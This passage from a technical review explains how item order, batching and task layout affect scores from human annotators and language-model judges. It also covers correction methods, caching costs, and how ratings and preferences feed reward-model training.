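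|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | 1, 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 1, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Sorting by score would put circle 2 below circle 1, because circle 1 got its 0.50 before the worker had seen any other circles. The correction algorithm instead uses each score to estimate how the item ranked among those the worker had seen so far. At position t, it finds the whole number r from 1 to t for which r/(t + 1) is closest to the score, and inserts the item at place r from the bottom of the list. The last score, 0.33, is 2/6, so circle 2 goes second from the bottom. A noisier score of 0.40 would give the same list, because it is also closer to 2/6 than to 3/6.

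No other way of turning relative ranks into scores avoids the problem. Suppose four items, numbered from worst to best, arrive in the order 1, 3, 4, 2. The last item is second from the bottom and better than the first, so it needs a higher score than the first. In the order 4, 1, 2, 3, the last item is third from the bottom and worse than the first, so it needs a lower score. The first item gets the same score in both orders, since the scorer has seen nothing else. An item second from the bottom would then have to score higher than one third from the bottom, which makes no sense.

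Real annotators have usually seen similar items before. Wang and Pananjady allow for this by assuming the annotator has already seen n₀ items, which changes the divisor from t + 1 to n₀ + t + 1. As n₀ grows, the corrected ranking gets closer to the ranking by raw scores.

The correction had mixed results on their own data. On the 240 workers' scores it overcorrected, especially with a small n₀, and sorting by raw scores generally worked well. On the ten-circle data it helped with an n₀ of 5 or 10, but the error stayed high with an n₀ of 0. It also helped on a third set of scores, described below. The researchers designed the orders in these last two experiments to cause problems, whereas the 240 workers saw every possible order equally often. The algorithm is therefore most useful when an unlucky order can't be changed, as in a competition that has already taken place. It also needs a good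 guess at n₀. Wang and Pananjady recommend it as a second opinion, for instance to flag job candidates whose rank changes after the correction.

### One label after another

Text annotation shows both contrast and attraction. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) used several well-known datasets to estimate how much each label depended on the previous one, after controlling for the item's correct label. Li and Ding used a similar method to study language-model judges.

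In two tasks with two possible answers, workers tended to switch answers from one item to the next. They judged whether one sentence follows from another in the first task, and which of two events happened first in the second. Among workers with at least 60% accuracy, the coefficients for the previous answer were −0.17 and −0.57. At −0.57, a worker who would otherwise have a 50% chance of giving an answer has a 36% chance if they gave the same answer to the previous item. Li and Ding found a tendency nearly twice as strong in Claude Haiku 4.5, though with different tasks and controls.

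Mathur and colleagues offer two explanations that they can't separate with their data. One is a contrast effect. The other is the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect even a short run of cases to be balanced, so after a "true" they think a "false" is due. Mathur and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue that found evidence of this fallacy in decisions by asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Wang and Pananjady note that the judges' and loan officers' decisions were negatively correlated with their previous ones.

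When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point slider, the effect was the opposite: their scores moved towards the previous score. Each standard deviation in the previous score shifted the next one by only 0.03 standard deviations for good workers, but by 0.19 for workers whose scores had failed the quality checks. Translations that followed a high-quality one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-quality one. Averaging the scores of fifteen workers reduced this difference only to 0.12, because all of them had seen the translations in the same order. Mathur and colleagues propose giving each worker a separate random order, so that the errors differ from worker to worker and averaging can remove them.

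Annotators sometimes notice the effect themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), four people rated 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's recollection, and the study didn't test it. But each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so an effect like this could explain some of their disagreement.

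### Screens and questions

The layout of a task can change the labels people give to the same items. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task in which they labeled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The same 3,000 tweets appeared in every version, with three annotators per tweet.

| Version | Offensive | Hate speech |
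|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The share of hate speech was a quarter higher in the fourth version than in the first. The single-screen version gave the fewest positive labels for both questions. Kern and colleagues suspect this design is also the most common, because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all their tweets twice, each question got more positive labels in the first pass than in the second, perhaps because they were tired by the second pass.

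The versions also disagreed about which tweets were hateful or offensive. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the majority labels from any two versions was 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. Some of that disagreement would exist even if the layouts were identical, because different people labelled each version and a majority of three votes is unstable. The study didn't run one version twice, so it doesn't show how much. The difference between the overall shares is better evidence of an effect from layout, because it rests on about 9,000 annotations per version.

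The layout also affected the models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, separately on the labels from each version and tested it on labels from all five. Its balanced accuracy on offensive language was 77.2% when trained on labels from the single screen and 79.2–80.2% when trained on labels from the other versions. For hate speech, training on the single-screen labels did not give the lowest accuracy.

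### When comparing beats scoring

In Wang and Pananjady's third experiment, workers ordered two circles more accurately when asked to compare them directly than when scoring them in sequence. Fifty workers scored circles in the order 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, where the model predicts a mistake between the first and last circles. Only 10 correctly gave the last circle a higher score than the first, much worse than guessing. When asked at the end which of the two was larger, 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Sixteen of those 25 had scored the two circles in the wrong order.

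Another fifty workers saw the circles in the order 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, so the last circle was the smallest. Of these, 49 gave scores that put the two circles in the right order, and 47 answered the comparison question correctly. Comparing the circles directly helped only when workers' use of the scale had shifted in a way that favored the wrong answer.

Thurstone's model makes this more precise. Suppose each impression of an item varies with a spread of σ, and the annotator's standard also moves between one score and the next with a spread of τ. The standard might move because of mood, or because the annotator has now seen better items. In a comparison both items face the same standard, so τ drops out. For two items with a true gap of d, the chances of putting them in the right order are

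$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+2\tau^2}}\right)\text{ by scoring}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2}}\right)\text{ by comparing},$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. If d, σ and τ are all 1, scoring is right 69% of the time and comparing 76%. If the standard never moves, both are right 76% of the time.

But a verdict records only which item won, while two scores also show by how much. When two items are nearly equal, one verdict contains 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the gap that two finely graded scores would contain if the annotator's standard stayed steady. Comparing therefore measures a small gap more precisely than scoring only if τ² is more than 0.57 times σ². When one item is so much better that it wins 98% of the time, a verdict contains only about 13% of that information, because the result is hardly in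 doubt. For a long list in which annotators read each item equally often under both methods, τ² has to be more than about 2.1 times σ² for comparing to be more precise, because an item's score includes only its own noise, while every comparison also includes the other item's.

So comparison works better when items are similar and annotators' standards vary, including when several annotators of different severity share the work. Scoring items one at a time is better for a long list of clearly different items with consistent annotators, and it is the only option when the label requires a fixed threshold. The calculation assumes that comparing adds no errors. A strong contrast effect, or a distraction that stands out only when two items are side by side, would weaken the case for comparison.

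Best-worst scaling is a compromise between comparing pairs and ranking every item. The annotator sees four items and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D. One answer therefore settles five of the six possible pairs, all but B against C, while splitting the same four items into two pairs would settle only two.

Each item appears in several random sets, and its score is the share of sets in which it was best minus the share in which it was worst. An item that was best in four of eight sets and worst in one scores 0.375. Annotators don't have to decide what a 3 means, so differences in how harshly they rate disappear. However, an item that happens to land in strong sets will look worse than it is, and the score, like any based on comparisons, has no absolute meaning.

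### People cannot start afresh

A language-model judge can score each item in a fresh prompt, but an annotator can't forget the previous item. Gailit and colleagues had two of their annotators rate 250 of the Estonian texts again after four months. The annotators recognised some of the texts but didn't remember their scores. Their new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.579 and 0.419. GPT-5 scored all 1,000 texts three times, and its runs correlated with each other at about 0.98.

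That comparison is unfair to the human annotators, because Gailit and colleagues chose 220 of the 250 texts because the annotators had disagreed about them. But it does show that much of the original disagreement was temporary. When the two annotators scored these texts a second time, the correlation between their scores rose from below 0.25 to 0.678, close to the 0.627 they had reached on the full set. A second reading would not have brought them together if they had held firm and opposing views about the texts. Their confidence was a poor guide to where they disagreed, with a correlation between confidence and disagreement of only −0.09 across annotators.

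People also learn the range as they go. In the translation ratings, the previous score's influence on good workers' ratings fell from 0.044 in the first third of a session to 0.032 in the second and 0.015 in the last. It didn't fall for workers who had failed the quality checks, which suggests that learning the range takes effort. A language model that scores one item per prompt never learns the range. One that scores a batch has already read every item, so it doesn't need to reserve extreme scores for items that might come later.

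Scores from experienced graders may not need correcting for order. Wang and Pananjady give the example of people who grade essays for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. These graders work full-time and see so many essays that they gradually get an accurate sense of the range. After that, they need only an occasional calibration essay, with feedback when their scores stray.

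## Making batch scores depend less on the batch

People who use language-model judges can reduce the effect of the batch on scores by voting over several prompts, retraining the judge, blocking the items from influencing one another inside the model, or going back to one item per prompt.

### Voting over orders and over batches

The simplest voting method is to grade the same batch in several random orders and take the majority decision for each item, as BatchPrompt (2024) does. Reordering changes an item's position and the arrangement of its neighbours, so the vote averages out both effects, but not the effect of which items are in the batch.

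Xie and Alanwar measured the remaining dependence on the batch in their nine-order experiment by counting how often the majority decisions differed between the two partitions. The ranges cover the five smaller models on harm and grading.

| Orders per batch | Share of flips that remained | Cost compared with one order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71–76% | 3 times |
| 5 | 60–69% | 5 times |
| 9 | 52–60% | 9 times |

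For Granite on the grading task, nine orders cut the flip rate from 21.9% to 12.4%.

Batch membership explains only some of the remaining flips. Xie and Alanwar calculate that nine orders would still leave 42–45% of the flips even if membership had no effect. Averaging nine scores divides the variance from order and slot by nine, but flips fall in proportion to the square root of the variance, so roughly a third remain. A majority vote leaves more flips than an average because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold. With unlimited orders, their fitted model predicts that 4.5–8.9% of items would still flip between partitions.

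Voting over fresh random batches, as Korikov and colleagues did for search results, also changes each item's neighbours, and it makes repeated votes agree more often. Two majorities of three batches each differed on 7.6–13.7% of items, compared with 10.8–21.9% for two single batches. But even the majority of fifteen batches differed from the verdict an item gets alone on 8.4–17.8% of items, depending on the model and task. Going from nine batches to fifteen changed these figures by at most 0.7 points, so adding more would hardly bring the two verdicts closer.

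The two votes can give different answers because each converges on the most common decision among the prompts it samples. Suppose a judge flags a comment in 70% of the orders of batch A, 40% of the orders of batch B, and 45% of all random batches. The judge also flags the comment when grading it alone.

| Method | Decision after many votes |
|---|---|
| Orders of batch A | flag |
| Orders of batch B | no flag |
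| Fresh random batches | no flag |
| Alone | flag |

Taking more votes makes each batch's answer more stable but doesn't bring the two batches' answers closer together. If one moderator uses a single order of batch A and another uses a single order of batch B, they disagree about this comment 54% of the time. If each takes the majority of nine orders, they disagree 69% of the time. Voting over orders does help with comments on which the judge usually gives the same answer in both batches. If the judge flags a comment in 80% of the orders of each batch, taking the majority of nine orders reduces disagreement from 32% to 4%.

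### Training for order consistency

Frohmann and colleagues instead trained the judge to give the same scores in any order. Their main judge, based on Qwen3-4B, rated search results from 0 to 3, with 20 passages in each prompt. In training, it scores the same 20 passages in two random orders. For each passage, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$(s_1-y)^2+\lambda\,\frac{(s_1-\bar s)^2+(s_2-\bar s)^2}{2},$$

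where s₁ and s₂ are the passage's scores in the two orders, s̄ is their mean, y is a target score and λ is a weight, set to 5 for this task. The targets came from the same model before training, so no stronger teacher was needed.

If a passage scores 2.4 in one order and 1.6 in the other, and its target is 2.2, the first term is 0.04 and the second is 5 × 0.16 = 0.80. Training therefore mostly pushes the two scores together. Without the first term, the judge could reach a loss of zero by giving every passage the same score.

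The table shows averages over 18 collections of search results. Overlap is the number of passages that pass a fixed threshold in both of two orders, divided by the number that pass in at least one. If ten passages pass in each order and eight of them pass in both, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. If nine pass in both, it is 0.82.

| Judge | NDCG@10 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one order | 0.370 | 0.439 |
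| Untrained, average of ten orders | 0.465 | 0.707 |
| Trained on scores from one order | 0.449 | 0.656 |
| Trained on scores averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.743 |
| Trained for order consistency | 0.459 | 0.835 |

One pass of the consistency-trained judge gave more stable selections than the average of ten passes of the judge without that training. Compared with ordinary training, consistency training raised overlap from 0.656 to 0.835 but raised NDCG@10 by only 0.010.

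NDCG@10 does not reflect the difference because it depends only on the order of the top ten passages, while a threshold depends on the value of every score. If the threshold is 0.50 and the passage in 30th place drops from 0.51 to 0.49, it is no longer selected, but NDCG@10 stays the same. Two equally relevant passages can also swap places in the top ten without changing NDCG@10. The passages that passed the threshold in only one order were often relevant (about 22%, compared with 44% of those that passed in both orders).

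Some of the benefit carried over to changes that the training hadn't included. When Frohmann and colleagues replaced one of a query's 100 candidate passages, the top ten changed in 65% of cases with ordinary training and 36% with consistency training. The judge was still sensitive to renamed passage labels, and reducing that sensitivity required a separate penalty.

This method requires access to the model's weights, and it reduces order dependence without eliminating it. The penalty applies only to differences between orders, so it does not move a batched score towards the score the item would get alone.

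It is also unclear how well the method would work for a judge that writes its verdicts one after another. Frohmann and colleagues instead give their judge a finished answer with a 0 in every grade position, then read the probabilities of the four grades at each position. The judge's earlier verdicts therefore can't influence later ones, which removes one of the two channels that Xie and Alanwar found.

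### Blocking attention between items

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. An attention mask stops it from drawing on some of them. In a batch, a mask can let the tokens of item 7 draw on the instructions and on item 7 itself, but not on items 1 to 6. The model then processes the instructions only once but handles each item as if the others weren't there.

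The verdicts are separable only if attention is blocked between the items' texts and each verdict depends only on the instructions, its own item and whatever the judge has already written about that item. Some earlier methods isolated the items but let the text generated afterwards draw on all of them, so the items could still affect one another's verdicts.

An item's position numbers must not depend on its place in the batch either. Models number the tokens they read and use the distances between those numbers. With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 300 per item, item 7 would normally start at position 3,801, but if scored alone it would start at 2,001, so every item in the batch has to start at 2,001. The item's key must also stay the same, since calling it c6 in one batch and c0 in another changes the text the judge reads.

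In *One Pass, Any Order*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) tested the mask and the shared positions separately. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to rank 25 films for a user, then shuffled the films and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ. Agreement was 0.886 with ordinary training, 0.539 with shared positions alone, 0.919 with the mask alone and 0.988 with both. Shared positions lowered agreement on their own, but when added to the mask they removed most of the remaining order dependence.

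Isolation reduced ranking quality, with NDCG@10 0.02 to 0.05 lower than with ordinary training across two models and two datasets. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model may lose useful comparisons between candidates. The same loss would affect a method such as BatchEval, which relies on comparing the items in a batch.

A mask can also keep written answers from influencing one another. In *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026) put many questions about a document in one prompt and generated all the answers in parallel. Each answer could draw only on the instructions, the document, its own question and its own earlier words, and it had the same position numbers as it would in a separate prompt.

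In exact arithmetic, this gives the same answers as separate prompts. With six open models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, 91.3–100% of the answers matched word for word, depending on the model and dataset. Glavas and colleagues attribute the mismatches to rounding. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token like a judge's grade, 99.1–100% matched. They didn't test grading, but a batch of items also consists of shared instructions followed by many independent parts.

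The existing model needed no retraining because the mask reproduced a prompt layout it could already handle. Other masks can make results worse. When Frohmann and colleagues added a different attention scheme, PINE, to their untrained judge, NDCG@10 on one collection fell by 0.122 and the rankings became less stable. Only people who run the model themselves can use masks, because commercial interfaces generally don't let users change the attention.

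### What isolation costs

Anyone can isolate items by giving each one its own prompt, and prompt caching has made this much cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the instructions and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. This adds one quantity to the earlier formula for batches, I/k + t: the fraction c of the normal price that a cached token costs. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item, in full-price tokens, as

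$$cI+t\ \text{ alone},\qquad \frac{I}{k}+t\ \text{ batched without a cache},\qquad \frac{cI}{k}+t\ \text{ batched with one},$$

where I is the length of the instructions, t the length of an item and k the number of items in a batch.

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each item takes 300, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price. Grading an item alone then costs as much as 2,300 full-price tokens without a cache, or 500 if the instructions are cached. In batches of 25, each item costs as much as 380 full-price tokens without a cache, or 308 with one.

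Cached input for some models now costs less than a tenth of the normal price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists it at 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.2, 5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 10% for most other models. The table shows the same calculation at each price.

| Price of cached tokens | Alone, cached | Batch of 25, no cache | Batch of 25, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 380 | 308 |
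| 5% | 400 | 380 | 304 |
| 2.5% | 350 | 380 | 302 |

Grading items one at a time with a cache is cheaper than batching without one whenever c is below 1/k, which is 4% for batches of 25. Batching with a cache is always cheaper still, but at the lowest price the two cached methods differ by only 48 tokens per item, or 16%.

Voting is expensive by comparison. At the 10% cache price, grading a cached batch in three orders costs 924 tokens per item, almost twice as much as grading the item alone. Nine orders cost 2,772, more than grading the item alone without a cache.

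The saving requires all the shared text to come before the item, because the cache covers only the beginning of a prompt. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the question after the items, so they would have to move it. The shared text must also meet a minimum length, which AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* gives as 512 tokens for several current Claude models, including Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Xie and Alanwar report minimums of up to 4,096 tokens for others.

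These models can't cache a prompt with only 300 tokens of instructions. A 300-token item then costs as much as 600 input tokens when scored alone and 312 in a batch of 25, so scoring items alone nearly doubles the input cost. Adding worked examples can make the prompt cheaper by bringing it up to the minimum length for caching. At 5% of the full price, 520 cached tokens of instructions and examples cost as much as 26 full-price tokens per item, which brings the total to 326. The examples may change the scores, so they need testing too.

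The formula also omits output tokens and the cost of writing to the cache. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude* puts the price of writing at 25% above that of normal input. Writing 2,000 tokens of instructions therefore costs as much as 2,500 normal input tokens, which adds about one token per item if 2,000 items use the same cache entry. The entry lasts five minutes or an hour on the Claude models that AWS lists, so the cost of writing it may recur if requests are infrequent.

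### Testing a batch before using it

Whether scoring items one at a time is worth the extra cost depends on how much batching changes the decisions, which can be measured without human labels. The procedure below follows Xie and Alanwar's design.

1. Draw a random sample of the items that the judge will grade in practice, and grade each one alone.
2. Divide the sample at random into batches of the planned size and grade them. Repeat with a new random division.
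3. Grade the first set of batches again with renamed keys, then with a reworded instruction, and then with no change at all.
4. Calculate the flip rate between the two divisions, between the first division and each repeat, and between each division and the single-item run. Also compare the share of positive decisions alone and in batches.

If dividing the items into different batches changes many more decisions than renaming or rewording does, the verdicts depend on the batch. By this test, Granite's grading decisions clearly depended on the batch, while star ratings depended on it much less. Batching can still shift verdicts consistently away from the single-item verdicts even when few decisions change between divisions, so the procedure includes the single-item run.

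The sample has to be fairly large. With 500 items, a measured flip rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, and with 2,000 items it is about 1.3. The real margins are somewhat wider because items in the same batch share a prompt.

If the batched and single-item decisions often differ, human labels can show which are more accurate, and only the items where they differ need labels. For yes-or-no decisions, exactly one of the two matches the human label on each of these items, and the remaining items affect both accuracies equally. Suppose 240 of 2,000 decisions differ, and people agree with the batch on 130 and with the single-item run on 110. Batching is then more accurate by 20 items, or one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

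## Labels for preference datasets and reward models

A developer who trains a chatbot on preferences usually only needs to know which responses to a prompt are better than others, whereas a moderator needs to know whether a comment crosses a threshold. Tied scores are therefore a bigger problem for the developer than a judge that is too harsh on every response.

### What annotators and judges saw

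OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but these are not independent judgments, because they all come from one person's ordering. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data. They solved this by training on all the pairs from each prompt together.

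For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}},$$

where r is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and y_w and y_l are the preferred and rejected responses. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores as strengths. Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt matters, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt and 2 to every score for another would leave the loss unchanged. Nothing in the training therefore ensures that a response with a score of 3 is better than a response to a different prompt with a score of 1. The researchers set the average score of human-written demonstrations to zero, but a single constant can't align the prompts with one another.

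*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four responses to each of about 64,000 instructions and used GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 saw all four responses together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues presented the responses together so that GPT-4 would not apply a different standard in each call. GPT-4 also saw each response alone to write a critique and give an overall score.

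Cui and colleagues trained one reward model with the joint scores and another with the overall scores, adding the same other datasets to both. On WebGPT, a set of human preferences that neither model had trained on, the model trained with joint scores was right on 65.2% of pairs and the other on 62.0%. On three other sets, their accuracy differed by at most one percentage point. Cui and colleagues suggest that seeing the responses together may have kept GPT-4's scoring consistent, or that scoring four separate qualities may give a more precise assessment than one overall score. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

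Annotators for HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, scored responses on an absolute scale but had two responses in front of them as they did so, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes each level of the scale, which runs from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, a 3 means mostly helpful with some room for improvement. The annotators rated both responses on five qualities, then said which was better and by how much. They could not call a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid.

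| Labels | Who gave them | Responses seen at once | What they returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | people | 4 to 9 | a ranking |
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | GPT-4 | 4 | scores for each response |
| UltraFeedback, overall | GPT-4 | 1 | a critique and a score |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 2 | scores for each response, then a preference |

Only UltraFeedback's overall scores are single-item scores. The other ratings are batch scores, and the neighbours may have affected them.

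### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons favour the same responses. They generated five responses to each instruction with Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo rated responses individually from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-3.5-Turbo saw each pair in both orders, and the result counted as a tie if the winner changed. The table compares the preferences implied by the ratings with those from the direct comparisons.

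| Outcome | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) | People (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| Ratings pick a winner, comparison ties | 19.4% | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 8.9% | 14.2% |

Ratings and pairwise comparisons disagreed on 58% of pairs for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% for people. In most of these disagreements, one method gave a tie and the other picked a winner. Reversals were much rarer. Agreement was still poor, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons matched on only 42% of pairs and would have matched on 38% by chance if they had been unrelated but tied just as often.

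Much of the disagreement between human ratings and human comparisons may be ordinary noise rather than an effect of the method. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, people's ratings and comparisons agreed 63% of the time. The two figures aren't fully equivalent, but they suggest that switching from ratings to comparisons changed the labels about as much as switching to another annotator. The pairs with conflicting labels were also closer in quality than the others.

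Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and people judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the responses individually, the gains were almost equal, at about 5 points for the model trained on ratings and 4.3 for the one trained on comparisons.

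Bansal and colleagues conclude that evaluation favours training on labels collected by the same method. The evidence for this is thin for ratings, where the lead was 0.7 points, or about four instructions. The claim is better supported for comparisons, since training on them gave an advantage only when people also evaluated by comparing. That advantage could have come partly from the amount of data, because GPT-3.5-Turbo supplied 46,500 comparisons but only 24,600 ratings.

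Ratings and preferences matched far better in HelpSteer2, where the strength of the preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. One likely reason is that the same annotators rated both responses side by side just before stating a preference, so their scores could have influenced the preference. The preferences also captured differences that the scores missed, as annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

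The published preferences look more reliable than the annotators were. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.489 for the raw preferences and 0.878 in the final dataset. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar preferences for each pair, then dropped pairs on which even these differed widely or cancelled out. Removing disagreement necessarily raises agreement, and it probably removed many close pairs. Annotators also preferred the second response more often than the first (41.6% of the time against 36.5%), which may be because they favoured what they had read last or because stronger models had written more of the second responses.

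### Training on ratings, preferences or both

HelpSteer2 has both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so Wang and colleagues could compare two ways of training a reward model. Regression teaches the model to predict the rating, while Bradley-Terry training teaches it to score the preferred response higher. They used Llama 3.1 70B and tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

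| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry on preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Weighting multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 for a slight, clear or strong preference, so a strong preference counts as if it appeared three times in the data. The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 corresponds to about nine prompts, which is too small to favour either method. The combined model's lead is also small, and that model learned from both sets of labels, so the extra data could explain its lead just as well as a benefit from mixing formats. If annotators have already read two responses, asking them for both ratings and a preference adds little work and may help.

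### Comparing answers to different questions

Preference datasets nearly always compare responses to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require this, and argue that comparing responses to different prompts gives more accurate labels.

Sun and colleagues argue that annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is large, and that gaps tend to be larger between responses to different prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the average quality varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2. Under their model of annotator errors, a typical annotator would label 67% of same-prompt pairs correctly and about 79% of cross-prompt pairs.

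They tested the idea with six versions of Gemma and Llama 3 and 40,000 simulated labels per reward model. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs were better at picking the best of 500 responses. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when one was much better than the other. Randomly sampled responses differed in quality almost as little as the deliberately similar ones, so the conditions that favour cross-prompt pairs may be common.

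There are two reasons to be cautious about cross-prompt comparisons. In the example above, four fifths of the variance in cross-prompt gaps comes from the prompts, so the labels, though more accurate, mostly teach the reward model which prompts get good answers rather than which answer to choose. The simulated annotator was also a reward model, which puts every response on one scale, and a person asked whether a poem is better than a proof may have no such scale. Cross-prompt comparisons are clearly useful for setting the offsets between prompts, which InstructGPT's training left undetermined.

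### Judges that look good overall but choose badly

Differences between prompts can also make a judge look better than it is. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. About three quarters of the variance in its scores, and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, lay between prompts. A judge can correlate well with the reference by recognising that some prompts get poor answers from every model, but this doesn't help with choosing among those answers.

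The study measures a judge's usefulness by recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves. If four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74 and the best choice gives 0.90. A judge that scores all four at 0.74 gets the average right but has a recovery of zero. In the study, GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

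The study then tested five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overstated every judge's performance, but it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. It was therefore a reasonable way to choose a judge, but it did not reliably show whether that judge was good enough. It is also easy to inflate, since adding one deliberately bad response per prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 without making GPT-5 any better at choosing among the other responses.

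Recalibration doesn't help because it keeps the scores in the same order. It's less clear whether pairwise comparison helps. With two responses per prompt, comparing them raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. With four, comparing only some of the pairs on 3,741 prompts gave 51.3%, against 20.7% for scores. But when GPT-5 compared every pair in a trial on 40 prompts, recovery was 68.6%, against 79.8% for single-item scores on the same prompts. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse with comparisons, at 12.3% against 26.2% on 100 prompts. These trials are small, and they used about twice as many tokens for comparisons as for scores.

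### Why group-based training needs only relative scores

Choosing within a prompt is also the basis of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several responses to one prompt, each gets a reward R, and the method computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

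Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8 give the same advantages as 5, 7, 9 and 11, or as 20, 40, 60 and 80. A judge's severity therefore cancels out, as long as it is the same for the whole group.

If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the rewards are nearly tied, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies the differences. Rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give advantages of −0.58 for the first three responses and 1.73 for the last, the same as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. A trivial difference, which may be noise, therefore gets as much weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

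The three ways of judging a group of eight responses have different weaknesses here.

| Protocol | Calls | Ties | Errors that don't cancel within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item scoring | 8 | common on coarse scales | separate noise in each call |
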